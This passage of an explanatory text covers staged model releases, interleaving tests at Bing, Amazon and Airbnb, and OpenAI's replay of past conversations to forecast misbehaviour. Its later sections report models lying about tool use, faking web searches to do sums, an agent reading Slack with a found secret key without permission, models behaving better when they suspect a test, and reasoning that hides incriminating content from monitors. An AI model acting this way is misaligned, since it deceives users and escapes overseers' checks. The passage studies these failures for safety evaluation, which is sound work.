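The challenger's total is much worse only because it handled more of Saturday's cases. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing the models within each day, or by recording each case's probability of assignment and weighting the results accordingly. They need to take the same care when a canary release grows from 1% of traffic to 50%. A company can preserve evidence on rare harms by guaranteeing each model a minimum share of cases, or by running a fixed test first and using a bandit only to choose among models that have passed.

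### Promotion in stages

A company can make the promotion decision in stages. Wu and Xu propose a *contract* that a candidate must satisfy before and during its release. They designed it mainly for new serving software but also intend it for new weights. Each clause specifies a measure, a limit, the groups of requests it covers and what happens if the candidate exceeds the limit. A minor violation goes into a log. A more serious one blocks promotion or diverts the affected requests to a safer configuration, and the most serious returns traffic to the reference version.

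The candidate goes through four stages:

1. Offline, engineers check its outputs on a fixed set of prompts.
2. In shadow, they check its speed and numerical behaviour under realistic load.
3. In a canary release, the system also replays some of the candidate's requests on the reference version.
4. If it stays within the contract for a set period, it takes over all traffic, and the spot checks continue.

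Wu and Xu tried the offline stage on seven configurations of one 7-billion-parameter model. One clause of the contract allowed at most 15% of prompts in any group to show more than a small change in next-token probabilities. In three configurations, the share was 9% to 11% over all 500 prompts but 27% to 34% among the 62 prompts for which the model was nearly undecided between two tokens. The contract therefore sent requests in the affected groups to a safer configuration, which a check on the overall share would not have done.

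The contract has no equivalent of a statistical test's error rates. One configuration exceeded the limit with 12 of 79 long prompts (15.2%) and would have met it with 11. During the canary stage, the system calculates a health score from the clause closest to its limit or furthest beyond it, and the score must stay above a threshold for the whole period. Because the system checks many guardrails repeatedly, a good candidate could easily fail by chance. Wu and Xu's experiments don't cover the later stages, so they can't show how often this would happen.

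Meta, the owner of Facebook, has had to deal with such false alarms. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks that every change to the company's production code or configuration must pass. At each stage of a release, the system compares measures such as crashes and error rates with fixed limits or with machines still running the old version. If a check fails, most systems roll the change back, while some pause and call an engineer. Teams can skip certain checks on the smallest canaries, where there is too little data to draw a conclusion, so a release can get through those stages without having passed every check.

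Meta's engineers had learned to ignore the checks because false alarms were so frequent. Over one year, the company reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Loosening every check would reduce false alarms but let more faults through, so Meta lets engineers try a revised check on 30 days of past data to see how many false alarms it would have raised and which known incidents it would have caught. Better default checks had the largest overall effect because most teams never changed the defaults.

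Uber uses a similar sequence for machine learning models. After a backtest and, for most critical uses, a shadow test, the candidate receives a small share of traffic. If its error rate, response time or processor use exceeds a set limit, the platform automatically restores the last version known to work. Uber also monitors prediction quality during the release, but a model that returned wrong predictions at normal speed wouldn't exceed any of those three limits.

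Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly, too often to give each new version a test like the one for the complaints assistant, which takes seven weeks including the wait for outcomes. For such frequent updates, automatic rollback amounts to a "no harm detected" rule, and its protection depends on which harms can appear within a few hours or days of release.

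## How interleaving compares two rankings

A test like the one for the complaints assistant needs tens of thousands of cases, partly because each customer deals with only one model. Search engines and online shops often need far fewer because their models, called *rankers*, produce an ordered list of items for each search, such as web pages, products or holiday homes. Interleaving merges the lists from two rankers and counts how many items people choose from each.

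### Merging the lists

Thorsten Joachims proposed the first version, now called *balanced interleaving*, in 2002. A program randomly chooses which ranker goes first, then takes items from the two lists in turn, working down from the top. If a ranker's next item is already in the merged list, that ranker misses its turn. To assign credit, the program finds how far down the two lists it had read when it added the lowest clicked item to the merged list. Each ranker gets credit for the clicked items it placed within that depth, so one click can count for both.

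Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims introduced *team-draft interleaving* in 2008. It merges two rankings much as two captains pick teams for a friendly match. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranker goes first. The program adds that ranker's highest item that isn't yet in the merged list, then does the same for the other ranker. A click counts only for the ranker that supplied the item. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, used the method on Microsoft's Bing search engine. They counted the ranker with more clicked results as the winner of each search and ignored ties. Their program also skipped near-copies of pages already in the list, since two rankers may return different copies of the same page.

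Airbnb, a website for booking places to stay, uses a variant that tosses the coin only once per search and compares items in pairs. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, give this example:

- Champion's list: a, b, c, d, e
- Candidate's list: b, c, a, f, g

Suppose the coin puts the champion first. The program then builds the merged list in three steps:

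1. The top items are a and b. They differ, so they form a pair, and the program adds a for the champion and b for the candidate.
2. The champion's next unused item is c, because b is already in the list. The candidate's is also c, so the program adds it once and credits it to neither ranker.
3. The next unused items are d and f, which form another pair.

The merged list is a, b, c, d, f, the same length as the originals. A booking of a or d counts in favour of the champion, and a booking of b or f counts in favour of the candidate. If the coin toss had put the candidate first, the list would have been b, a, c, f, d.

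Guests may search for several days before booking, so Airbnb credits a booking to every search in the experiment that showed the guest the booked listing. It then counts each guest once, for whichever ranker won more of the guest's pairs. The company also checks that each ranker supplied the first item in about half of the pairs, and discards the experiment otherwise.

### Turning choices into a score

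Chapelle, Joachims, Radlinski and Yue (2012) summarise the results in a single preference score, in which a tie counts as half a win:

preference = (wins + ½ × ties) / (wins + losses + ties) − ½

If the candidate wins 40% of searches, loses 30% and ties the other 30%, its score is 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.50, or 5%. A score of zero means that users have no preference overall. Airbnb subtracts the share of guests who favour the champion from the share who favour the candidate, which would give 10% for the same results. Neither figure means that people will click or buy that much more.

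Ties don't affect whether the result is statistically significant. With 1,000 independent searches, the candidate would have 400 wins and 300 losses. McNemar's statistic would be 100² / 700, or about 14, which is clearly significant.

### When one list is a shifted copy of the other

Balanced interleaving can favour one ranker even if people click at random. Suppose the champion's list is a, b, c, d, and the candidate moves a to the bottom, giving b, c, d, a. The merged list is either a, b, c, d or b, a, c, d. A single click on b, c or d counts for the candidate, which placed all three one position higher, while a click on a counts for the champion. A single random click would therefore favour the candidate three times out of four.

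*Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) found that such cases were not rare and did not affect both rankers equally. If an update moves one product up, every product it passes moves down one place, so the bias always works against the updated ranker. In three of ten experiments, uncorrected balanced interleaving picked the opposite winner from an A/B test of the same two rankers.

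Bi and colleagues correct the bias by dividing each ranker's credit by the share of positions that could have earned it credit. In the example, that share is three quarters for the candidate and one quarter for the champion, so a click on b, c or d is worth 1⅓ points and a click on a is worth 4. Random clicks then give both rankers the same score on average. The correction can cause errors if no users are interested in the shifted items, because it penalises a ranker for an advantage that brought it no clicks.

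Team-draft interleaving doesn't have this bias, but it can miss real differences. Suppose everyone who searches wants item c. The candidate's list is better because it puts c second instead of third. But once a and b are in the merged list, c comes next for both rankers, so a coin toss decides which gets the credit. Airbnb's version credits neither. Zhang and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because a shift of one or two places is a poor sign of which ranker is better. But their evidence is thin. In a related method, ignoring shifts of up to two places instead of one raised the correlation with A/B tests only from 0.64 to 0.66.

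*Probabilistic interleaving* can detect the difference in the position of c. It gives every item some chance of selection at each turn, with higher chances for items near the top, and divides the credit according to all the ways the merged list could have arisen. The method takes much more computation and can push good results down the page.

Amazon also had a practical reason to keep the balanced method. It answers nearly a third of its search traffic with stored results, which it can return faster than new ones. Balanced interleaving produces only two possible merged lists for each pair of originals, so the company can store both. Tossing a coin in every round produces far more possible lists. Airbnb's single toss also limits the number to two.

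### Why interleaving needs less data

Like a shadow deployment, interleaving produces paired data. Each person sees both rankers' results for the same search, so differences between people, such as how ready they are to book, largely cancel out.

Interleaving can also need far fewer guests than an A/B test because it measures a quantity that can change much more. Suppose 2% of guests make a booking and the candidate would raise this to 2.02%. An A/B test with 80% power and a two-sided error rate of 5% would need about 7.7 million guests per model, or 15.4 million in total. Most guests who book would have found something on either model's list, so the candidate's share of bookings from merged lists can differ from half by much more than total bookings change. If that share is 52%, an interleaving test with the same power and error rate needs only about 4,900 bookings. These would come from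 about 245,000 guests, roughly one sixtieth as many as the A/B test needs. However, the interleaving test would show only which model's items people chose, not whether more people booked.

In *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023) assume that a user clicks an item if they look at it and find it relevant. In this model, interleaving picks the wrong winner less often than A/B testing if users tend to leave once they have found something relevant, even without differences between users. If the chance of looking at an item doesn't depend on how relevant the items are, the two methods pick the wrong winner equally often.

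Suppose someone wants a recipe for onion soup. If they see only the weaker ranker's list, they may scroll to a decent recipe in fourth place and click it, so an A/B test records a click for that ranker. In a merged list, they would probably find a good recipe from the better ranker first and leave. The weaker ranker loses a click it would have received on its own, which makes the difference between the two rankers easier to detect. A student who opens every relevant result wouldn't produce this effect.

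Iizuka and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on nine collections of search data. Their proof covers a simplified method that tosses a coin for each position, and it assumes the two lists have no items in common. Successive versions of a ranker usually return many of the same items, so the proof doesn't establish how large the advantage is in a typical update.

### Evidence from search engines and shops

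The researchers who introduced team-draft interleaving tested it on the search engine of arXiv.org, an archive of scientific papers. They deliberately made some rankings worse so that they would know which one should win each comparison. Balanced and team-draft interleaving both reliably identified the better ranking with the available traffic, but none of eight ordinary measures, such as the number of clicks or how often people abandoned a search, did so.

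At Bing, Radlinski and Craswell tested smaller differences, typical of normal development. They compared five pairs of rankers, using about 220,000 searches with clicks for each pair, and had trained judges rate the results of about 12,000 other searches. Interleaving and the judges' ratings tended to agree. For very small differences, 50,000 searches with interleaved results were about as reliable as 5,000 judged searches. For one minor update, a standard measure based on the judges' ratings still left the winner uncertain after 10,000 searches.

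In 2012, Chapelle and colleagues brought together evidence on interleaving from arXiv.org, Bing and Yahoo. Zhang and colleagues point out that this work doesn't cover whether interleaving agrees with A/B tests. A company deciding on an update needs to know this, because an A/B test measures what happens when people see only the new ranker's results.

Bi and colleagues compared interleaving with A/B testing in ten experiments at Amazon. They took pairs of rankers from recent A/B tests and interleaved them for two to four weeks, with between 2.6 million and 54 million shopping sessions per experiment. After they corrected for bias, the two methods favoured the same ranker in all ten experiments, and their estimates of the effect on revenue had a correlation of 0.89. To measure sensitivity, they repeated the analysis on progressively smaller random samples. Interleaving needed about one sixtieth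 as many sessions as A/B testing to reach a significant result consistently.

*Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 75 pairs of interleaving and A/B tests at Amazon, with three measures for each pair. The two methods disagreed on which ranker was better about as often as random error would predict. Their results were roughly linearly related, so Amazon can use past pairs to convert an interleaving score into an expected A/B result. For one new ranker, this predicted a 0.32% fall in one measure (confidence interval: 0.21% to 0.43% fall). The A/B test measured a 0.15% fall (confidence interval: 0.42% fall to 0.12% rise). Interleaving used only 1.15% as much data as the A/B test.

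Amazon also interleaved ten rankers in all 45 possible pairs. The results put them in a consistent order, apart from some ties, with no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Bi and colleagues estimate that A/B testing would have needed 2.5 times as much traffic. This saving is much smaller than the sixtyfold one for a single pair, probably because one A/B test can compare all ten rankers with only ten groups of users.

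Interleaving and A/B tests agreed less closely at Airbnb. Zhang and colleagues compared 29 interleaving tests with A/B tests of the same rankers, leaving out rankers that engineers had changed substantially between the two. The methods agreed on which ranker was better 82% of the time, and the correlation between their estimates was 0.6. Interleaving needed about one fiftieth of the traffic. Chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, so 82% is good enough to help choose candidates for A/B tests, but not to replace those tests. Random error in the A/B tests may explain some of the disagreements.

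Interleaving detected large faults faster than A/B testing. Airbnb's engineers built a ranker that moved a randomly chosen listing to the top of the page. Interleaving detected the harm to bookings with one day of data from a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks.

### A ranker that lost only when interleaved

More data wouldn't have resolved some of the disagreements between Airbnb's interleaving and A/B tests. In one case, engineers wanted to improve a second objective without reducing bookings. Their candidate sorted listings by booking probability, as usual, and then rearranged some to serve the second objective. In the A/B test, guests who saw the rearranged list booked about as often as guests who saw the champion's. In the interleaving test, the candidate lost by a large and statistically significant margin.

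Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the merged list paired listings. Guests saw each listing that the candidate had moved up next to one from the champion that they were more likely to book, and they often chose the champion's. In the A/B test, guests in the candidate's group saw only the candidate's list and still booked a place to stay. The interleaving result accurately measured which listings guests preferred, but the engineers needed to know whether the new list would reduce bookings.

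The same problem can arise whenever a ranker improves the list as a whole. Suppose the candidate's list mixes flats, cabins and hotels, while the champion's is nearly all flats. Merging the two reduces the variety the candidate was designed to provide. Airbnb also uses its search results to draw a map, and a merged list could disrupt that map.

### Computing both lists but showing one

Airbnb's alternative, *counterfactual evaluation*, leaves the lists intact. It assigns each guest at random to the champion or the candidate, as in an A/B test, but computes both models' lists for every search. If the guest books a listing, the system looks up that listing's position in the list the guest didn't see.

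Suppose a guest in the candidate's group books a listing that the candidate had put second and the champion ninth. One of Airbnb's measures calculates the candidate's gain as

gain = 1 − γ^(difference in position − 2)

In the formula, γ represents how quickly guests lose interest as they move down the page. With γ at 0.9, the gain is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If both rankers had put the listing second, the gain would have been zero. The formula ignores differences of two places or fewer, so bookings that provide little information about the difference between the rankers add no noise to the comparison.

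Guests tend to book listings near the top, so whichever list a guest sees has an advantage. To account for this, Airbnb takes the candidate's gains among guests who saw the candidate's list and subtracts the champion's gains among guests who saw the champion's list. Airbnb's main measure combines this difference with another that gives less weight to bookings of listings in similar positions.

In 30 experiments that Airbnb later repeated as A/B tests, the main measure had a correlation of 0.65 with the A/B results and needed about one fifteenth of the A/B tests' traffic. The gain measure alone had a correlation of 0.66 and needed about one hundredth of that traffic. In later experiments with rankers like the one that had lost when interleaved, counterfactual evaluation didn't show the same bias, because each guest saw a complete list from one ranker.

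Counterfactual evaluation has a different weakness, because it gives both rankers the same record of what the guest has just clicked. If the champion's list leads a guest to open several beach houses, a candidate that makes better use of recent clicks can move beach houses up its own hidden list, and so benefit from information that the champion's results produced. Zhang and colleagues found that this was the main cause of unreliable results, and advise trusting the method less when two rankers differ greatly in how they use such information.

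### What a preference can show about harm

An interleaving score measures only how one ranker performs against the other. If both rankers put the same fraudulent listing first, Airbnb's program credits it to neither, and the fraud doesn't affect the result. If only the candidate includes the listing and guests book it for its low price, each booking counts in the candidate's favour. A company that wants to detect fraud has to check the listings separately.

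Interleaving can't trace some harms to either ranker. If a guest complains about a particular flat, the company can see which ranker supplied it. But if the guest gives up after an hour of searching, the cause may be the merged list as a whole. Guardrail metrics that describe a whole visit, such as time spent or requests for help, therefore still need an A/B test.

The smaller sample also makes rare harms harder to detect. Suppose the candidate returns a dangerous product once in 100,000 searches. In an A/B test of 10 million searches, the candidate would handle half and return the product about 50 times. An interleaving test with one fiftieth of the traffic would cover only 200,000 searches, and the product would come up about twice. The test may show which ranker users prefer long before it provides useful evidence about the dangerous product.

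Everyone in an interleaving test sees some of the candidate's results, though a smaller test exposes fewer people. When Airbnb tested a ranker that put random listings at the top, real guests received the worse results until the engineers stopped the test.

### Choosing between two chatbot answers

Interleaving works for search because people can judge each item in a list separately, but a chatbot's answer is usually a connected text. If one model recommends repairing a laptop and another recommends replacing it, alternating their sentences would produce nonsense, and nobody could tell which model caused the user's reaction.

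Counterfactual evaluation doesn't transfer easily to chatbots either. When a guest books a flat, Airbnb can find the same flat in the hidden list. But a user who thanks a chatbot for its answer gives no information about the answer the other model would have given.

The nearest equivalent to interleaving is to show the user both answers side by side and ask them to choose. In both methods, the same person compares both models on the same request. The company can randomise which answer appears on the left and use the same preference score, counting "about equal" as a tie.

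Radlinski and Craswell objected to side-by-side comparisons of search results because they require a different interface, so users are no longer searching in a natural setting. A chatbot user also has to read two answers instead of one, and those who vote may not be typical. Most vote before acting on the advice, so someone may prefer the clearer of two repair guides and only later discover that it left out a step. Votes are therefore a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. Users also see both answers, so a harmful answer from the candidate would reach them.

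Choices of this kind also determine public rankings of language models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that a few companies could test many versions there in private and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. As with the ten equally good challengers, the highest of 27 scores would probably overstate how good the top version was.

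Side-by-side choices are harder to use when the models take actions as well as write text. If a user asks for a train ticket, two agents can each propose a journey, but only one should buy the ticket. The user can compare the proposals, but the company can check the purchase only for the agent the user chose.

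## Replaying past conversations with a candidate language model

A developer can replay past conversations to find out how a candidate chatbot would answer real users without showing them the answers. OpenAI uses a version of this method, called *Deployment Simulation*, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on models from the company's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Three of these researchers described an earlier form, "production evaluations", in December 2025.

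### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from the champion's recent traffic and keeps each one with the conversation that led up to it.
2. The candidate writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
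4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer settles on a grader, a language model with fixed instructions for recognising it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders measure how often the new model misbehaves in real use, and the developer compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked the champion for a cheap hotel in Lisbon and then asked whether it had checked the prices. The candidate receives the conversation up to and including the second question, and answers it. If 20 of 100,000 replayed conversations end with a false claim to have checked something, the forecast for such claims is 20 per 100,000 replies. The grader can recognise the lie from the reply and the model's reasoning, without knowing what the user did next, so the problem of selective labels doesn't arise.

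Unlike a live shadow, replay can't test speed or reliability under load, and its inputs may be months old. But a developer can replay conversations before connecting the candidate to any production system, and can replay them again after fixing a fault. Engineers usually compare a shadow model's answers with the champion's answers to the same requests, while OpenAI compares its forecast from replay with the candidate's own behavior after release.

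As in a live shadow, the candidate has to continue from the champion's earlier replies. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. However, their graders labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so this finding is weak evidence about harms that build up gradually.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, API use, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

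Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team couldn't have fitted the April forecasts to the results, but OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for two earlier models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were entirely retrospective.

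Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a real rate of 10 per 100,000, where a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.67. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser tool to do sums while pretending to search.

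| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replaying past conversations correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that the rates of harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking would fall, but all three rose.

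OpenAI usually predicts such changes with a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Across the three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the six changes that the prompts missed concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't show a change between models. Only four of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4, and replay predicted the direction of all four.

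A forecast that nothing would change was harder for replay to beat. Williams and colleagues scored each GPT-5.4 forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases they later counted. Replay scored better than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). A typing error hid this result at first. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was and gave a p-value of 0.20.

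The no-change assumption did well because many rates hardly moved. Replay was closer to the truth than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this to decide when to trust the forecast, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. The figure of 12 out of 13 has the same limitation, since it covers only changes that turned out to be large. When smaller changes are included, replay correctly predicted the direction of 20 out of 27, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted 16.

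The evidence on new kinds of misbehaviour comes from a single case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later detected it by running their audit on a simulation of that release. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

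The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate, because a developer who believed this forecast would have stopped worrying about a problem that was about to triple.

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't reproduce real conditions, or because users send the new model different requests. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Write "5.4 → 5.2" for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, and "5.4 → 5.4" for the rate when it answers conversations from its own. Then

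real rate / forecast = (real rate / 5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4 / 5.4 → 5.2)

The first factor measures the error from the simulation, because the model and the conversations are the same and only the conditions differ. The second measures the error from the change in conversations. Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 misbehaves at a rate of 15 when it replays its own conversations, and the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations was 12. The simulation accounts for a factor of 2 and the conversations for a factor of 1.25, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5. The two errors can also partly cancel. If the forecast had been 24, it would have been too low by a factor of only 1.25, even with the same simulation error.

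Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without the simulation's errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service's, a problem they have since corrected.

The effect of changed inputs was probably small because each model in the series differed only modestly from the one before. A model that can do something quite new may attract requests that nobody sent to its predecessor. Even while a single model was in service, the rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week than they did between models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

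OpenAI changed the comparison for its next forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in July, describes replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 and the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so that any fault in the simulation that affects both models equally cancels out. The results pointed to a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 30% in false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for the number of behaviours it tested, so some changes may be false alarms.

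The system card also shows how easily a developer can lose the ability to carry out the fifth step. OpenAI had made similar estimates for GPT-5.5 in April, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those estimates with what happened.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Tests often contain obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

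Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks about its conduct being tested. Finally, they searched the chain of thought for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

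| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of conduct | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in tests of conduct, 0% in tests of ability |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

In most of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

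These results are good evidence that replay removes the obvious clues. They don't show that a model could never tell a replay from a real conversation, because the researchers asked the detector to spot tests in general, not replays. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas a real candidate sees another model's replies in place of its own. A capable candidate might notice the difference in style or an out-of-date reference.

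Suppose a model lies about its work in 1% of the conversations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. It always recognises standard tests, so its measured rate of lying on them is zero. Replay would expose the lying, because the model suspects a test in 5% of replayed conversations and so lies in 0.95% of them, about the same rate as in real use.

Replay might not expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is monitoring it. OpenAI gives the example of a model that sees that a user's data are sensitive and concludes that the company is less likely to keep a record of what the model does. The ChatGPT study left out temporary chats and business customers' conversations, where a model might have more reason to think this. Replay would also miss a model that waits for an opportunity that rarely comes up in ordinary conversation.

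*Deployment Awareness* argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it first appears, because a model may recognise most tests without recognising all of them. A model that recognised 99% of 10,000 tests would still mistake 100 of them for real conversations. Routinely replaying real conversations may also help, because a model then can't be sure that any conversation is real, however natural it looks.

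### Agents and simulated tools

An AI agent acts through tools, so the developer has to decide what happens when the candidate uses one during a replay. If the candidate can reach live systems, it may delete real files or leak real secrets, which are the harms the developer wants to forecast. The systems have also changed since the original conversation, so a file that the champion edited in March may no longer exist in June.

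OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. The candidate issues a command, and the second model writes the response that the tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The record of the original task, so that it can return the same response to the same command.
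- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator can run commands.
- A database of commands and responses from other tasks.
- Access to network services that lets it read data but not change anything.

The original record becomes less useful as the candidate's actions diverge from the champion's. If both models run the same test, the simulator can copy the recorded result, but if the candidate then queries a database that the champion never opened, the simulator has to work out or invent a plausible reply.

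To test realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, GPT-5.4, the real ending of a task and a simulated one in random order, and asked which was real. Random guessing would pick the simulated ending half the time. GPT-5.4 picked it 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% with all of them. Other judges might still tell the endings apart, because the team had improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, and the simulator may have become good at fooling GPT-5.4 in particular. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, later simulations were picked as real about 42% of the time.

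A second check compares the rates of misbehaviour in simulation with those in real use. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, the two rates were only just within the margin of error of each other. OpenAI also used simulated tools to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5, and saw an increase of similar size when employees used the model. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the old model's traffic.

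OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a larger comparison. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replayed the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks, and a monitoring model flagged actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra in 34 tasks and Sol in 73. At most 107 tasks were flagged for only one model, so McNemar's statistic is at least 39² / 107, or about 14, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of Astra's misbehavior was still serious. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret key and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking permission.

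Judging by their reasoning, Astra also seemed to suspect a test more often than Sol did, in 9.6% of the tasks compared with 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but OpenAI gives this figure less weight because several different models produced that traffic. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this removes only the suspicions that the models wrote down. Williams and colleagues found that replayed traffic resembled real traffic with GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, but this may not hold for a stronger model working with simulated tools.

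### Replay by outsiders

Independent researchers can't obtain OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. *WildChat* contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

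Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat conversations as in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. However, the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

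Public conversations also allow comparisons between different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 check the responses for any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. One explanation is that how a model behaves in ordinary chats is related to how it behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another, that Petri's overall scores depend largely on common failings such as invented facts. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

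### Reliance on readable reasoning

Graders often need a model's chain of thought to recognise dishonesty. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, the answer alone doesn't show whether its reasoning treated the date as fact or as a guess. Outsiders usually can't see this reasoning, so Williams and colleagues repeated the WildChat test without it. For the dishonest and other misaligned behaviours, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But the effect varied between behaviours, and Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

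OpenAI can see its models' reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. According to the Astra system card, Astra has more control than Sol over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. The monitoring model judged the replayed Codex tasks by reading this reasoning, so flags may have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because misbehaviour became harder to see. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be recognisable even without the reasoning, but that deliberately poor work would be hard to tell from an honest mistake. Transformer, a publication about AI, called the combination of evaluation awareness and less readable reasoning worrying.

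The trend extends beyond one company's tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that examines leading models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind that report, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

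Checking the forecasts after release wouldn't reveal lies that the graders miss, because the same graders measure both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a new model lies about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, and the graders detect only half of the lies. The forecast and the measured rate after release would both be 100 per 100,000, so the forecast would look accurate even though it was half the true rate.

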